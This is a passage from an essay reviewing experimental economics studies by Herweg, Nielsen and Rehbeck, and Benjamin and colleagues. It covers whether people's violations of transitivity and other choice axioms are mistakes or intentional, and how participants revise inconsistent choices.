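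Herweg and colleagues also classified the participants. About 55% didn't fit any category, often because they kept endorsing an axiom that they kept violating, or treated one axiom differently from another. Of the rest, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% violated at least one axiom intentionally and made no mistakes. That last group was about 23% of all participants. Intentional cycles were rarer, at about 13% of participants, mainly because only 28% violated transitivity at all.

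These results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's largely because of whom the researchers counted, not how the lotteries looked on the screen. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional. But Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues likewise left out everyone who had not selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell below half.

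In Bonn, roughly half of the clear violations by people who accept transitivity were mistakes. Among everyone with a cycle, most of the clear violations were intentional, partly because many of these people had never accepted transitivity. A study that leaves those people out will overstate the share of people whose acceptance of transitivity gives them a reason to change.

But the label "intentional" probably covers some people who never rejected the axiom. As Nielsen and Rehbeck note of their own design, someone who agrees with an axiom but expects to follow it anyway has little reason to select it. She may also like to make her own choices. If she then violates the axiom without noticing and skips through the revisions, Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. In about 90% of all cases, people didn't change their minds about the axiom. The clearest evidence of rejection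 comes from the 29% of intentional cases in which people endorsed the axiom, then withdrew their endorsement after seeing their choices.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, presents the same experiment as a test of whether people who violate the axioms would prefer to hand their decisions to someone who follows them. For transitivity, 68% of the participants were willing to let the choice assistant decide, compared with 83% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. The difference may be due to the missing opposite rules, but the wording, lotteries and participants also differed. Similar shares of the willing and unwilling participants had at least one cycle in their choices (about 27% and 31%).

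### Knowing which choice to change

A person may want consistent preferences without knowing which preference to give up. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for transitivity don't distinguish wanting consistency from knowing how to achieve it, because any change that removes the conflict counts as a correction. If three diners had the same cycle of preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom, and each resolved it differently, all three would count as having corrected their choices to fit the axiom.

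The rule doesn't help the diner choose a repair either because, as with the narrow-scope requirement, the result depends on which two of her preferences it starts from. If she selects the rule, whoever decides which questions come first also decides the repair.

Benjamin and colleagues gathered better evidence by asking 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Of these, 237 came back two to four weeks later to do it again. The students never saw an axiom. When a student's choices between pairs of plans formed a cycle, the researchers showed her all the plans together, with a message that they "could not figure out how to rank these" options. She could then rank them or tick a box to refuse.

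The returning students saw 591 such cycles over the two sessions and ranked the plans in 73% of them. When they refused to rank them, they most often said they didn't know which plan they preferred. Only 15% of refusals were because the plans seemed equally good.

This shows that most people are willing to rank their options when asked. It is weaker evidence that they object to cycles, because anyone who agrees to rank the plans has to give a transitive answer. Before the choices began, Benjamin and colleagues described a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes form a cycle. More than half of the students said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices. Their answers were almost unrelated to the number of cycles in their own choices.

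Benjamin and colleagues used a similar method for other inconsistencies. They showed students two of their own choices that should have matched, such as choices about the same gamble described in two ways, and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. As a check, they also showed pairs that did match. The returning students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs to make them match but changed only 2% of the matching ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked.

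The students may still have sensed that the researchers wanted consistency. Benjamin and colleagues regret writing that a student had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere, since the word hints at an error. Two other results suggest that a wish to please the researchers does not fully explain the students' revisions. In an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people who got a chance to revise their earlier choices, with no mention of any inconsistency, raised their average score on a version of Afriat's index of consistency from 0.68 to 0.76. Among the Cornell students, inconsistencies fell overall from 22% of those possible to 8%, but one kind stayed at 14%. It arose when students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have corrected this too.

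When students revised their choices, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Gilboa's test treats these cases alike, since the students changed their choices on reflection in both. But the students whose preferences had changed were not claiming that their earlier choices were mistaken, and those choices may have suited the preferences they had then.

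Benjamin and colleagues compared the two sessions to find out whether the students were getting closer to a settled view. If revision helps people discover what they want, their final choices should agree across sessions more often than their initial ones. Agreement rose from 68% to 72% overall, and from 73% to 78% among students who saw the same amounts of money both times. The overall increase is too large to be chance, so the revisions were not arbitrary. But it is small compared with the drop in inconsistencies between choices made in the same session, which fell by almost two thirds.

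The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back to 0.8 when the second began, and the students had to rank their options again. Most of them faced different amounts of money the second time, so many of these cycles were new. In the first session, the students had put a particular set of plans in order without much changing how they compared plans.
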